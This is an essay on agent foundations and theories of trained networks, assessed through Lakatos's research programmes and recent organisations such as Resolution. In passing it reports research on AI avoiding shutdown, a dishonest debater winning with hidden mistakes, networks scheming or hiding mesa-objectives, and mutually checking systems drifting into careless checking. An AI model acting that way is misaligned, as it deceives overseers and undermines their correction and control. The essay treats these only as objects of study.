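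Such scores can rise for reasons unrelated to convergence. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers give 2,304, so larger models have more chances to match by luck. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the items to see what scores unrelated representations would get. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), after this correction the tendency of larger models to be more alike largely disappeared on the global measures, including CKA, but remained clear for neighbour overlap. Larger models were more alike in which items they placed near each other, but not in the distances between items.

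Gröger and colleagues concluded that only local neighbourhoods converge, and called this the Aristotelian view. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that applying the correction to the best match across layers can itself remove the global trend, so global convergence is still an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their shared design, and training made the models less alike. The trained models were most similar in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. CKA is one of the disputed measures, so the exact numbers may not mean much, but any claim that learning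 about the world makes networks alike needs to be checked against untrained networks.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models' representations converge "already overwhelming", but grants that there is no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. It suggests, more modestly, that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data.

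The modest reading would be enough for natural abstraction, which also doesn't require distances to match across networks. The theorem implies only that one agent's latent is a function of another's, and that function need not preserve distances. If one network encoded the temperature of gases and another encoded its square, each gas would have mostly the same neighbours in both networks, but the distances between gases would differ. Gröger and colleagues found this pattern, so their result does not count against Wentworth's theory, even though it weakens the Platonic hypothesis.

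It doesn't strongly support him either. Networks trained on similar text with similar designs could represent the same inputs as neighbours without using natural latents, and none of these measures identifies the variable that two networks share. A better test would copy Simplex's method. Researchers could generate data with a known natural latent and another latent that is just as useful for prediction but fails the redundancy condition. They could then train networks of different designs on the data and check whether the networks' representations of the natural latent match more closely than their representations of the other.

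## From theorems to tested predictions

An experiment on data with a known natural latent would be useful because researchers would know, before training any network, which result would count against the theory. Experiments can't refute most results in agent foundations, such as the theorem that logical inductors exist. Researchers who develop theories of trained networks use different criteria for success because experiments can refute their theories.

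### Five kinds of success

- An *ideal theorem* is a proof about something defined by what it achieves, such as an optimal agent. It is certain, but it applies to a real system only if the system is enough like the ideal.
- A *conditional theorem* is a proof about networks that relies on assumptions real networks don't meet, such as exact Bayesian learning from unlimited data.
- A *retrospective fit* is a match between theory and measurement that researchers found after seeing the measurements.
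- An *advance prediction* is a claim that researchers derived from theory and stated before the measurement that could refute it.
- An *intervention* is a change to a network or its training data that has the effect the theory implies.

Retrospective fits are weak evidence because a researcher can look for them in many places. Suppose a researcher compares a curve with 20 independent features of a network's behaviour, each with a 5 per cent chance of matching by luck. The chance of at least one lucky match is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. If the researcher had named a single feature beforehand, the chance would have been 5 per cent.

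A successful intervention is much harder to attribute to luck, but the same change might also have followed from another theory. For example, nearly any account of learning would have predicted that Wang and Murfet could stop the induction circuit from forming by giving no weight to the examples that require it.

| Work | Kind of success | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant and colleagues, logical inductors | Ideal theorem | None | They exist, but may learn very slowly |
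| Turner and colleagues, power-seeking | Ideal theorem | None | Avoiding shutdown is optimal for most rewards |
| Richens and colleagues, world models | Ideal theorem | None | An agent's choices determine a model of its environment |
| Watanabe, free energy | Conditional theorem | Singular models in general | Bayesian learners trade accuracy against λ |
| Hoogland and colleagues, stages of training | Retrospective fit | 3 million parameters | Stages in λ matched changes in behaviour |
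| Gordon and colleagues, clusters of tokens | Retrospective fit | 14 million parameters | About half the clusters matched features found by another method |
| Ji and colleagues, bracket circuit | Retrospective fit, not found | 1 billion parameters | The measure closest to λ hardly followed the circuit's growth |
| Lau and colleagues, estimates of λ | Advance prediction | Linear networks of up to 100 million parameters | Estimates closely followed a known formula |
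| Chen and colleagues, pentagon and hexagon | Advance prediction | 18 parameters | The posterior switched close to the predicted point |
| Shai and colleagues, belief states | Advance prediction | Small transformers | Networks encoded the calculated belief states |
| Balcells and colleagues, replaced beliefs | Intervention | Up to 9 billion parameters | Predictions moved towards the inserted belief |
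| Wang and Murfet, bracket rules | Intervention | Small transformers | Networks shifted towards the chosen rule |
| Wang and colleagues, reward model | Intervention | 9 billion parameters | Bias towards style fell, but overall accuracy did not rise |

Researchers usually publish a prediction together with its result, so readers can seldom check which came first, but they can check whether the measurement could have influenced the prediction. The work on belief states does best by this standard. Shai and colleagues calculated the fractal for Mess3 and the 36 belief states of RRXOR from the probabilities that define those processes, and nothing they measured in a network could have changed the answers. They did have some freedom in choosing how to look for the belief states in a network, since the theory doesn't imply that a linear probe will find them. The later experiment with five parallel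 processes was a weaker test of the theory itself, because the theory allowed a network to track the processes either jointly or separately.

The formula that Lau and colleagues used as a benchmark also came before their estimates, but comparing the two tested their measuring method, not a claim about what networks learn. Chen and colleagues' prediction is more convincing about the direction of the switch than about the number of examples at which it happens. Watanabe's formula requires the switch to go from the simpler pentagon to the more accurate hexagon. But its two main terms alone put the switch at about 445 examples, and the predicted 600 depends on the smaller terms. The prediction also concerned samples from the Bayesian posterior, and gradient descent never made the switch.

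Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk from September of that year, described the idea behind patterning as a hope, although his group had by then tried a simple version. Wang and Murfet published their results four months later. In the bracket experiment, they correctly predicted which rule each change to the data would favour, but they were wrong about how one change would affect λ. This error is good evidence that they didn't adjust their predictions afterwards. They say the whole method depends on susceptibilities being sensitive to a network's internal structure, and on changes to the data measurably changing those susceptibilities. As a check, they suppressed the "spacing fin", a pattern that an earlier study had found in a network's susceptibilities, and grew a similar one for delimiters.

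The most clearly dated prediction is the July 2023 hypothesis that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions for researchers to organise their study of the network around those transitions. The hypothesis is hard to refute because it included no thresholds. For example, Pythia-1B gradually learned to match brackets, but a supporter could treat this as one exception among many skills.

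### The case for theorems alone

Alex Altair, the independent researcher whose agenda leaves out experiments, defended this choice in a 2025 LessWrong essay, *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and building one to study it could be fatal. He doesn't think current AI models can stand in for them, because these models don't show the phenomenon he is interested in.

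He also thinks he already has the information he needs. Chemists had to do experiments because everyday observations are consistent with many possible laws of matter. With AI, we already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, but we don't understand what follows from them. One open question he gives is what fraction of AI systems will undergo instrumental convergence.

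Altair's main comparison is with computability theory. Once mathematicians had the right definition of a computer, they could prove things about all computers, whatever the machines were made of. They proved, for example, that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Altair believes that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out this theory without knowing anything about transistors, if they had needed it to save the world. He adds that much of the theory of quantum computing was developed before any quantum computer existed.

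Altair wrote that Alan Turing developed the theory so that people could build better computers. Some commenters replied that Turing was solving a problem in pure mathematics that David Hilbert had posed, and that his practical work came later. They are right, but this hardly weakens the comparison. Pure mathematics that turned out to describe machines nobody had built yet is an even better precedent for what Altair hopes to do.

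The longest reply made a stronger objection, that computability theory is famous because it succeeded. Most elegant mathematics never finds an application, and computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition. Another commenter answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that relativity and information theory also began with someone thinking hard. The critic replied that scientists then tested such ideas and threw many of them away. The critic has the better argument, because the dispute was about how a theorist with no experiments would ever discover that a theory was wrong, not about whether theorists should think first.

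A more sympathetic commenter suggested that agents might be more like other complex systems than like computers, and that theory often follows observation in those systems. In animals, for example, the rate of energy use grows roughly as the ¾ power of body mass, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists measured this long before anyone derived it from the way blood vessels branch. We don't yet know whether a theory of agents will be more like theories of computers or theories of other complex systems, so Altair can't assume the more convenient answer.

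Another critic on LessWrong compared agent foundations to string theory, whose distinctive effects appear only at energies far beyond any experiment. A defender replied that the goal was a general theory of agency, which would make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. When the critic asked for examples, one researcher said they had predicted that language models, without extra training, would be reasonably good at predicting data drawn from the Solomonoff distribution, which weights programs in the same way as AIXI's prior. The models apparently are, though the researcher called the connection "very loose".

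The lack of predictions is harder to excuse in a theory of agents than in string theory. Physicists can't build an accelerator powerful enough to test string theory, but people and AI models, which are at least partly agents, are easy to observe. As the longest reply suggests, a good place to start is to find out which aspects of a person's or a model's behaviour a theory of agents describes well.

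Still, not every theorem needs an experiment. Leike and Hutter didn't need one to show that AIXI can get stuck with a bad prior, because AIXI's behavior follows from its definition. Experiments are necessary when someone uses a theorem to predict what a real AI will do. Altair partly accepts this. In the comments, he says he means to apply his theory eventually and constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. But after more than three years, he doesn't yet have a theory that makes claims strong enough to check.

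His claim that he already has enough information is harder to defend. The fraction of AI systems that will seek power depends on which goals training selects, which in turn depends on the inductive bias of training. We know the rule gradient descent uses to change the weights, but nobody can work out from that rule alone what a large network will learn.

### What a theory of networks should predict

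Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, agree with Altair that we know the laws, but draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers know the equation for each step and can record every weight. Training is hard to understand because it is complex. Experiments are also cheap and quick, so their first advice to newcomers is to run them often.

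They call the theory they expect *learning mechanics*. It should start from the basic description of training, make quantitative claims that simple, repeatable measurements can check, and be explicit about where it stops applying. They want it to predict summary quantities, such as a network's loss, and prefer accurate predictions about typical cases to rigorous bounds on the worst case. The world-model theorem shows why someone might prefer this, since its bound becomes infinite if an agent always fails at even one achievable goal.

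A toy example shows what such a theory can do. Suppose a network computes $f(x) = uvx$ and the data require $uv = 35$. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit, but if training takes very small steps, we can predict which pair it will find. The gradient moves $u$ in proportion to $v$, and $v$ in proportion to $u$, by the same factor. So $u^2$ and $v^2$ change by equal amounts, and $u^2 - v^2$ stays constant. If the network starts at $u = 5$ and $v = 1$, this difference is 24, so training must end at $u = 7$ and $v = 5$, even though $u = 5$ and $v = 7$ would fit the data equally well. Simon and colleagues describe similar conserved quantities in realistic networks, where the larger and noisier steps of ordinary training change these quantities slightly, in predictable ways.

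Engineers already use another result of this kind. With standard settings, the best learning rate (the step size) changes with a network's width, so they would have to search for it again at every size. A theory of infinitely wide networks shows how to scale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can therefore tune a small network and predict a good learning rate for a large one before they train it. The theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at ordinary widths, but a conditional theorem still led to successful predictions.

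Simon and colleagues also propose a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws, which is to calculate from first principles how quickly loss falls as training data grows. The part of the loss that more data can remove tends to shrink in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the amount of data. If α is 0.1, training on ten times as much data leaves 79 per cent of that loss, and if α is 0.3, it leaves 50 per cent. Researchers can measure α in small runs and extrapolate, but this doesn't explain its value. According to Simon and colleagues, no existing framework can reliably derive α in realistic settings. They see researchers in singular learning theory as sharing their goal but using different tools.

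Even a theory that passed this test might not help much with alignment, because it could predict a network's loss exactly without showing whether the network was scheming. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will provide rigorous foundations for safety work. But they compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's mechanisms to biology, and the study of its goals and personality to psychology, and they place learning mechanics furthest from psychology.

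Hoogland, a co-founder of Timaeus, uses the history of steam engines to argue more fully that safety still needs theory. In 1817 a boiler on a steam packet exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests. There were also calls for research into how gases behave at high temperature and pressure, and thermodynamics followed some decades later. Hoogland compares safety valves to the guardrails on present AI systems, and pressure tests to evaluations for dangerous capabilities. His history also supports a point he doesn't stress, that engineers could fit safety valves without waiting for thermodynamics.

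In his own theory, Hoogland treats training as Bayesian learning because, he admits, a direct theory of gradient descent is too hard. He then checks whether the resulting predictions hold for ordinary networks. On this approach, a theorem that doesn't strictly apply to networks is still useful if it keeps producing correct predictions.

### Guarantees under assumptions

Theorists of trained networks still pursue proofs. In 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK government's AI Security Institute founded a non-profit to look for stronger reasons to trust very capable AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported its launch in June under the name Sequent. Two weeks after the launch, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said it would be renamed Resolution because a formal verification startup was already using the name Sequent.

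In its founding statement, Resolution says it wants grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. These could come from a better scientific understanding of how networks learn, or from an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that some training method makes the chance of unsafe behaviour tolerably low given enough data and training time. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, then move real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It is not trying to prove guarantees for neural networks themselves.

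Debate shows how such an assumption can fail. In this method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, and the hope is that training them to win will make them honest. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described an early test with people. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had human debaters argue about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several flaws in the method, but one remained. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument whose mistake neither side could locate. If the honest debater suspected a mistake, the dishonest one could challenge them to point to it. A proof that honesty wins would therefore have to assume that the honest side can find the mistake. Irving says that this problem is easy to describe in theory, but that nobody has a good solution.

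Resolution values proofs highly, and at one point says that a proof "is worth a thousand experiments". But it also says that its theories and proofs will be toy ones, so another test could always add confidence, even after a formal proof. These claims are compatible if proofs mainly help decide which ideas deserve more work. Resolution wants AI systems to do much of its research, and they will probably produce many ideas that look promising but are wrong. An idea that survives both a proof and an experiment is less likely to be wrong.

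The statement also includes a concession that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. That must include Timaeus, even though its work, according to the statement, has practical applications at the scale of a billion parameters. Consistent with the concession, none of the interventions in the table involved a frontier model. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues trained it on the reweighted data from their smaller reward model.

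Resolution will have much more money than theorists in this field are used to. It originally aimed to raise 100 to 150 million dollars, and later announced a grant of 160 million dollars from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. The base grant is 108 million, and the other 52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power it needs. Resolution will spend some of the money on AI systems that help with research and on small and medium-sized experiments, but it plans no large training runs. The announcement reports no research results.

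### Whether small successes carry over

Irving also worries about the experiments themselves. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argues that AI may change abruptly once it passes human ability, because people will no longer be able to judge its work reliably. All our evidence comes from before that point. Altair has a similar reason for not doing experiments, but Irving responds by choosing experiments more carefully.

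One of Irving's examples is Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind was developing in about 2022. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and it did so fairly well. When they trained it to write poetry too, it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalise better. Irving agreed that they might, but said that developers rely on this generalisation too much.

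The mathematics of susceptibilities has a similar limit. A susceptibility is a first derivative, so it describes the effect of a small change in the data. Suppose some property of a network changes by $h - 5h^2$ when we replace a fraction $h$ of its training data. For $h = 0.01$, the derivative predicts a rise of 0.01, and the true rise is 0.0095. For $h = 0.5$, it predicts a rise of 0.5, but the property falls by 0.75. Hoogland suggests that adding a few higher-order terms might be enough for larger changes, as it often is in physics. That may be too hopeful, because singular learning theory predicts that a learner can switch abruptly between solutions, and we may learn little about one solution from measurements made near another.

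Irving describes three ways to get evidence about future systems now. Researchers can study the most capable models available, which is mostly what AI companies do. They can write down a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and ask which training methods would work on it. Or they can design a small experiment around an obstacle they expect to matter later. For example, a Go program trained for long enough against one fixed, weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, but then loses badly to a strong player. This suggests that researchers can use a weak supervisor, rather than a superhuman AI, to study what happens when an AI outgrows its supervisor.

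Researchers can only build in the obstacles they have thought of, and some of these obstacles require abilities that present models lack. According to Irving, models that debate each other become inaccurate after a few turns, while people can keep a debate going for hours. A good result for debate today would therefore be weak evidence about much longer debates between stronger models.

A network's size is an easier problem than its abilities, because researchers can test the same claim at several sizes. Wang and colleagues' reweighted data reduced bias in reward models of three sizes, which is encouraging. But Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and most of the successful predictions about belief states and λ come from such cases. The theory behind the learning-rate rule specifies how a quantity should change as networks get wider, so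 engineers can make a prediction about a network before building it. Nobody seems to have a comparable rule for λ or belief states.

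## Whether this is still agent foundations

Researchers who judge their results by such different standards may not be working on the same thing, even if people call both kinds of work "agent foundations". Whether the name fits both depends on what makes two bodies of work one research programme.

### Lakatos's test

The best-known answer comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who was responding to Karl Popper. Popper thought that scientists should make risky predictions and reject a theory when a prediction fails. Lakatos objected that good scientists often keep a theory after a failed prediction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains. For decades, astronomers knew that Newton's laws couldn't account for a shift in Mercury's orbit, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep Newton's theory until Einstein had a better one.

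Lakatos therefore evaluated whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. The theories in a programme share a *hard core* of claims that researchers refuse to give up. For Newtonians, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. These laws alone don't predict where a planet will be tonight, so astronomers also need a *protective belt* of assumptions about the masses and positions of the bodies. When a prediction fails, they revise the belt and keep the core. A programme also includes hints on how to revise the belt, called its *positive heuristic*. If a planet strays from its expected orbit, for example, a Newtonian looks for another body pulling on it.

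This strategy could protect any theory forever, so Lakatos added a condition. A programme is *progressive* if its successive theories predict new facts and some of these predictions come true. Otherwise it is *degenerating*. A prediction counts as new only if it doesn't also follow from rival programmes or conventional wisdom. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to correctly predict the return of a comet. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and when it happened in Russia, they added a theory to explain why.

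According to PhilPapers' *research programs* entry, a shared hard core connects the theories in a programme. A common question is not enough, since Descartes and Newton both tried to explain how the planets move around the sun but had rival programmes.

### Two hard cores

Any hard core for agent foundations is a reconstruction. For the narrow sense of the term, the decision theory and logic associated with MIRI, a plausible one is:

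- Powerful AI systems will have goals and will choose their actions to achieve them.
- Much of what follows from having goals is the same whatever an agent is made of.
- Researchers can work out what follows by defining an ideal and proving things about it, before any dangerous agent exists.

AIXI's choice of prior is part of the protective belt. When Leike and Hutter showed that a bad prior can trap AIXI, researchers kept the idea of studying an ideal agent and looked for agents that explore more.

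It is less clear where expected utility belongs. *"We are confused about agency"* (Wyeth, 2026) describes agent foundations as a research programme that "accreted around MIRI". Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI, is about 65 per cent confident that the slogan in his title is wrong. A commenter replied that expected-utility maximisation is the field's current paradigm, and that its anomalies are clues to a better one. Wyeth answered that expected utility works quite well for ideal agents, but that he doesn't expect an equally clean theory of agents with limited computation. He compares agency to life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, but many different mechanisms. Both can work in agent foundations despite this disagreement, so expected utility is probably part of the belt.

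The theory of trained networks needs a different core:

- Training gives a network its internal structure, and this structure determines what the network does in new situations.
- The structure follows from features of the data and the loss landscape that mathematics can describe.

In *38.2*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, told Daniel Filan that the core idea of singular learning theory (SLT) is that the geometry of the loss landscape is key to understanding neural networks. He added that SLT's predictions about development are for Bayesian learners, and that much of the work is finding out whether those predictions carry over to gradient descent. That makes the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent part of the protective belt. Chen and colleagues treated it this way. When gradient descent never switched from pentagon to hexagon, they proposed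 a weaker, one-way link and kept the geometry.

Hoogland's example of a discovery illustrates the positive heuristic. His group measured the complexity of separate parts of a two-layer transformer during training. At one point the first layer's complexity began to fall while the second layer's was still rising, which suggested that information was moving between them. The researchers checked some cases and found that certain memorised phrases had moved. They then found attention heads in the two layers working together on nested punctuation, where a writer has to close a quotation mark before closing the bracket around it. SLT did not predict this circuit, so finding it did not confirm a new prediction in Lakatos's sense, but the researchers used the geometry to decide where to look.

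The belief-state experiments confirmed a new prediction, that a network trained on the RRXOR process would store the first bit even though that bit doesn't help predict the second. The theory of trained networks is therefore progressive, though so far only for small networks.

| | Ideal agents | Singular learning theory | Computational mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How should an agent reason and decide? | Which solution does training find, and how does its structure form? | What does a good predictor have to keep track of? |
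| Object | Agents defined by what they achieve | Networks and their loss landscapes | Networks trained on a known process |
| Method | Definitions and proofs | Theorems about Bayesian learners, then measurements | Exact calculations, then probes |
| Standard | Proof | Predictions and interventions that work | Networks that encode the calculated beliefs |

Ideal reasoners appear in all three columns. Nobody could run SLT's Bayesian learner on a large network, and computational mechanics starts from an observer who updates perfectly. Researchers in agent foundations want to understand the ideal itself, while theorists of networks use these ideals to predict what a network will do and revise their assumptions if it does something else.

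These are therefore separate programmes by Lakatos's test, because either core could fail without affecting the other. If λ were unrelated to the solutions gradient descent finds, the proof that logical inductors exist would still hold. Likewise, we could have a perfect theory of how an agent should trust its successor and still not know whether a network retains the first bit of RRXOR. The same argument separates SLT from computational mechanics, which share only a rather small core.

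### Progress in mathematics

A defender of agent foundations could object that Lakatos designed this test for empirical science. In *Empirical vs. Mathematical Joints of Nature* (2024), Alex Altair and Elizabeth find it unclear what a paradigm would be in agent foundations, because the field is more like mathematics.

Lakatos had earlier written a dialogue about progress in mathematics, using Leonhard Euler's conjecture about solids with flat faces. The conjecture is that *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many corners, edges and faces, so the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A student in the dialogue wants to abandon the conjecture, but the teacher keeps the proof and uses counterexamples to work out which solids it covers, which leaves mathematicians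 with a sharper definition than they started with.

Agent foundations has made progress of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues required traders to be continuous because sentences that refer to their own prices would otherwise break the proof that logical inductors exist. Similarly, Thornley used an agent with incomplete preferences as a counterexample to the coherence arguments.

Lakatos also saw how this method can go wrong. If mathematicians exclude every solid that violates Euler's formula, they are left claiming only that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds. Expected-utility theory could become empty in the same way, since, as Rohin Shah pointed out, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even a rigorous proof shows only that the theorem is true if the axioms are. So agent foundations earns credit for its concepts under this second test, but the test can't show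 that those concepts describe any AI.

### Who uses the name

Theorists who study networks seldom call their own work agent foundations, so the suspicion that they borrowed the older field's name is mostly wrong. Hoogland described Timaeus to Filan as an organisation that works on applications of SLT. He also described ILIAD, a 2024 conference on theoretical approaches to AI safety, as bringing together SLT, computational mechanics, agent foundations and other approaches. He evidently regards these as different subjects.

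Altair makes the same distinction in a footnote to his LessWrong essay on why he runs no experiments. He writes that other subfields of AI safety can usefully experiment on existing models because they ask different questions, such as how to interpret those models. He considers this research valuable and much closer to a standard science.

The people who broadened the term "agent foundations" were trying to build a field. In November 2023, Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott published a dialogue about where agent foundations should go next. They used the term for roughly any conceptual and formal work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment, and said this was broader than MIRI's work on decision theory and logic. Ammann wanted many methods but a narrow set of leading questions. She argued that every approach leaves out some details, and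 nobody knows in advance which ones matter for understanding agency.

Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether this broad field needed a new name and whether the old one was "cursed". He had heard suggestions such as "mathematical alignment" and "agent mechanics". MacDermott was discussing how to recruit established academics, with Murfet's move into alignment as an example, when he wondered whether "alignment theory" would be more relevant than agency. Field-builders could explain the basic problems of alignment to newcomers, who could then decide whether studying agency was a good way to work on them. "Alignment theory" seems the better name for the whole field, since it doesn't imply that a statistician or physicist must begin with agents.

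*"Foundations of Intelligent Systems" not "Agent Foundations"*, a short LessWrong post, proposes a different name because its author doubts that the systems that shape the long-term future will be agents. The post argues that the most powerful models don't fit the concept neatly, and that a model could transform the world without becoming a superhuman agent. The author also believes that thinking can largely be separated from wanting, and would prefer AI that amplifies people's abilities over AI that acts independently. DragonGod had a similar doubt about selection theorems. The argument is somewhat weaker now that coding agents have improved, although a model that carries out long tasks still need not have a stable goal.

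The post's list of "foundations" includes Embedded Agency and MIRI's work on reliable agents, but also natural abstraction, selection theorems, ambitious interpretability and other science of deep learning. The list is useful for deciding what to read, but as a research programme in Lakatos's sense it would have almost no core, because the items share little beyond the belief that intelligent systems can be understood.

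### How funders and surveys file the work

LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* index uses the term broadly. Its introduction draws mostly on *Embedded Agency*, but in September 2026 its entries included an explainer on computational mechanics, the proceedings of ILIAD, and Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents, alongside AIXI and logical induction. Such an index shows what readers find related, which is weaker evidence than how researchers describe themselves.

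Resolution, whose founders include several people from Timaeus, divides the work differently. Its list of research areas has agent foundations under game theory, along with the design of rules and incentives. SLT and computational mechanics are under learning theory, with other theories of deep learning.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a £30 million funding programme. In the *Learning Theory* area of its research agenda, UK AISI asks whether the local learning coefficient can predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty, and recommends Piotrowski and colleagues' work on how attention builds beliefs. But the area also includes a problem from Vanessa Kosoy's research, which LessWrong's index lists under agent foundations.

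The 2025 *Shallow Review*, a survey of technical AI safety, gives a third answer. Its *Theory* page has separate entries for agent foundations, natural abstraction and Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. It describes agent foundations as seeking philosophical clarity and mathematical definitions of things like agency, optimisation, decision theory and concepts. SLT is in a different part of the survey, on looking inside models, where the *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* entry says the aim is to detect structures as they form, so that researchers can predict dangerous capabilities and intervene early.

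Kosoy's agenda appears under agent foundations in one list, next to SLT in another, and as a separate subject in a third. Each body sorted the work for its own purpose, not to settle what counts as a research programme. But Resolution and the *Shallow Review* both separate SLT from agent foundations, which fits how Hoogland and Altair describe their own work.

### Four views of the relation

The newer work can be seen as a continuation of agent foundations because it still asks the old questions. UK AISI asks whether a network might pass through phases with different mesa-objectives (goals that a trained network may acquire for itself), and whether anyone could reconstruct those goals from saved checkpoints and gradients. Demski and Garrabrant were already worried in 2018 that parts of an agent might pursue their own goals.

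The continuity could also be mathematical. One of Wyeth's commenters argued that a full theory of agents with limited computation should turn into the theory of unlimited agents as the limit is relaxed, much as relativity gives Newton's results at low speeds. Wyeth replied that a clean theory of limited agents would do this if one exists, but that the argument doesn't show that one does.

SLT offers a partial example, in which the amount of data grows without limit instead of the computing power. In the free-energy formula, the penalty for complexity is λ log *n*, or (λ log *n*)/*n* per example. For a solution with a λ of 10, the per-example penalty is about 0.07 after a thousand examples and 0.00014 after a million. With enough data, the learner therefore picks the most accurate solution available, as an ideal predictor would. But even in this limit, SLT isn't a theory of how an agent ought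 to choose, and it doesn't determine which goal the network has.

Natural abstraction seems to fit the continuity view well, because Wentworth developed it within agent foundations and uses it to ask about minds in general. Its connection with agency comes from that larger plan, since the theorem about natural latents is about prediction and contains no goals or actions. When a reader asked about applications, one of the theorem's developers replied that they wanted to work out the core of a theory of agency first, and that anyone trying to apply the theorem directly to language models was probably very confused.

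The view that this is a new programme under an old label is right that the hard cores differ, but the label comes mainly from field-builders and the people who maintain indexes. Natural abstraction also fits this view poorly, because its theorem covers any two predictors that meet its conditions, whether ideal or trained. Its standard so far is proof, as in agent foundations, but its best evidence is about networks. It could belong to either programme or be a small programme of its own.

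Resolution aims for a division of labour in which partial success in one area fills a gap left by another. In one of its examples, game theorists might prove that debate between two AI systems has a safe *equilibrium*, a state in which neither system gains by changing its strategy alone. The proof would be useless if training never reached that equilibrium.

A toy game shows how that could happen. Suppose two AI systems check each other's work. Careful checking earns 4 points if the other system is also careful and nothing otherwise, while careless checking always earns 3. Both being careful and both being careless are equilibria, and the first is better for both systems. But if each system is careful 70 per cent of the time, being careful earns an average of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points, less than the 3 from being careless. Training that rewards whatever earns more will then make both systems careless.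 They reach the better equilibrium only if they start out careful more than 75 per cent of the time. Game theory is enough to find the two equilibria, but predicting which one the systems reach requires learning theory, to determine where training starts and how it moves.

Resolution expects SLT to need similar help. SLT might show when to intervene in training and what can be changed, but not how the model ought to behave. Resolution adds that some deep ideas from agent foundations might be useful on top of existing language models. It argues for having researchers from these areas in one organisation because, if superintelligence is a few years away, groups that exchange ideas only every six months would get very few exchanges before it arrives.

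For now this is more a plan than a description. Troiani and Murfet's bound, which relates AIXI's prior to λ, is one of the few results that connect the theory of ideal agents to the theory of trained networks. Natural abstraction would be a good place to look for another. Its theorem gives a condition for translating one mind's concept into another's. A theory of training might let us determine whether networks learn concepts that meet this condition, but nobody has yet combined the two.

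The most deflationary view is that the theory of trained networks is ordinary deep-learning theory that alignment funders happen to pay for. UK AISI's list of open problems includes familiar questions from deep-learning theory, such as why some batch sizes and learning rates work better than others, what momentum does, and why normalising a network's activity helps training. SLT came from Bayesian statistics and computational mechanics from physics, and their theorems don't depend on concerns about AI.

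This is mostly correct about the mathematics, but alignment changes which problems researchers choose. Ordinary theorists mainly want to know how low the loss will go, while alignment researchers also have a reason to care about differences that don't show up in the loss. Wang and Murfet chose a task where two rules for checking brackets have the same loss, and tried to control which one a network learned. UK AISI asks for a measurable sign that a model is hiding a goal. The nearest relatives of natural abstraction are in statistics, not deep-learning theory. One is the *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps everything the data reveal about an unknown quantity.

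Research on ideal agents and research on trained networks are at present best described as separate programmes with a common aim. They could become a division of labour if researchers find more results that need both.

### Work on ideal agents since the shift

Research on agent foundations has continued alongside the newer programmes. For 2025, the *Shallow Review* lists ten papers under agent foundations, ten under natural abstraction, six under Kosoy's agenda and twelve outputs under learning dynamics. These counts depend partly on the editors' choices, but they don't suggest that researchers have abandoned the field.

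The work continued in 2026. Altair's research group, Dovetail, scheduled another round of talks by its fellows in January. Organisers also announced a 2026 agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University, after one in 2025. Wyeth published an essay on AI safety from the perspective of AIXI in March, and a new organisation, AIXI Labs, announced itself in July. In September, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez began a series of posts that starts from logical induction.

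Kosoy's agenda is the most ambitious. According to the *Shallow Review*, it aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AIs we want, and that defines what it means for two agents to be aligned. The theory would provide formal requirements for a training method. Wyeth thinks most agendas in the field focus on one confusion about agency, while Kosoy and Alexander Appel attack the whole problem directly. He thinks they should continue because they are very good at it.

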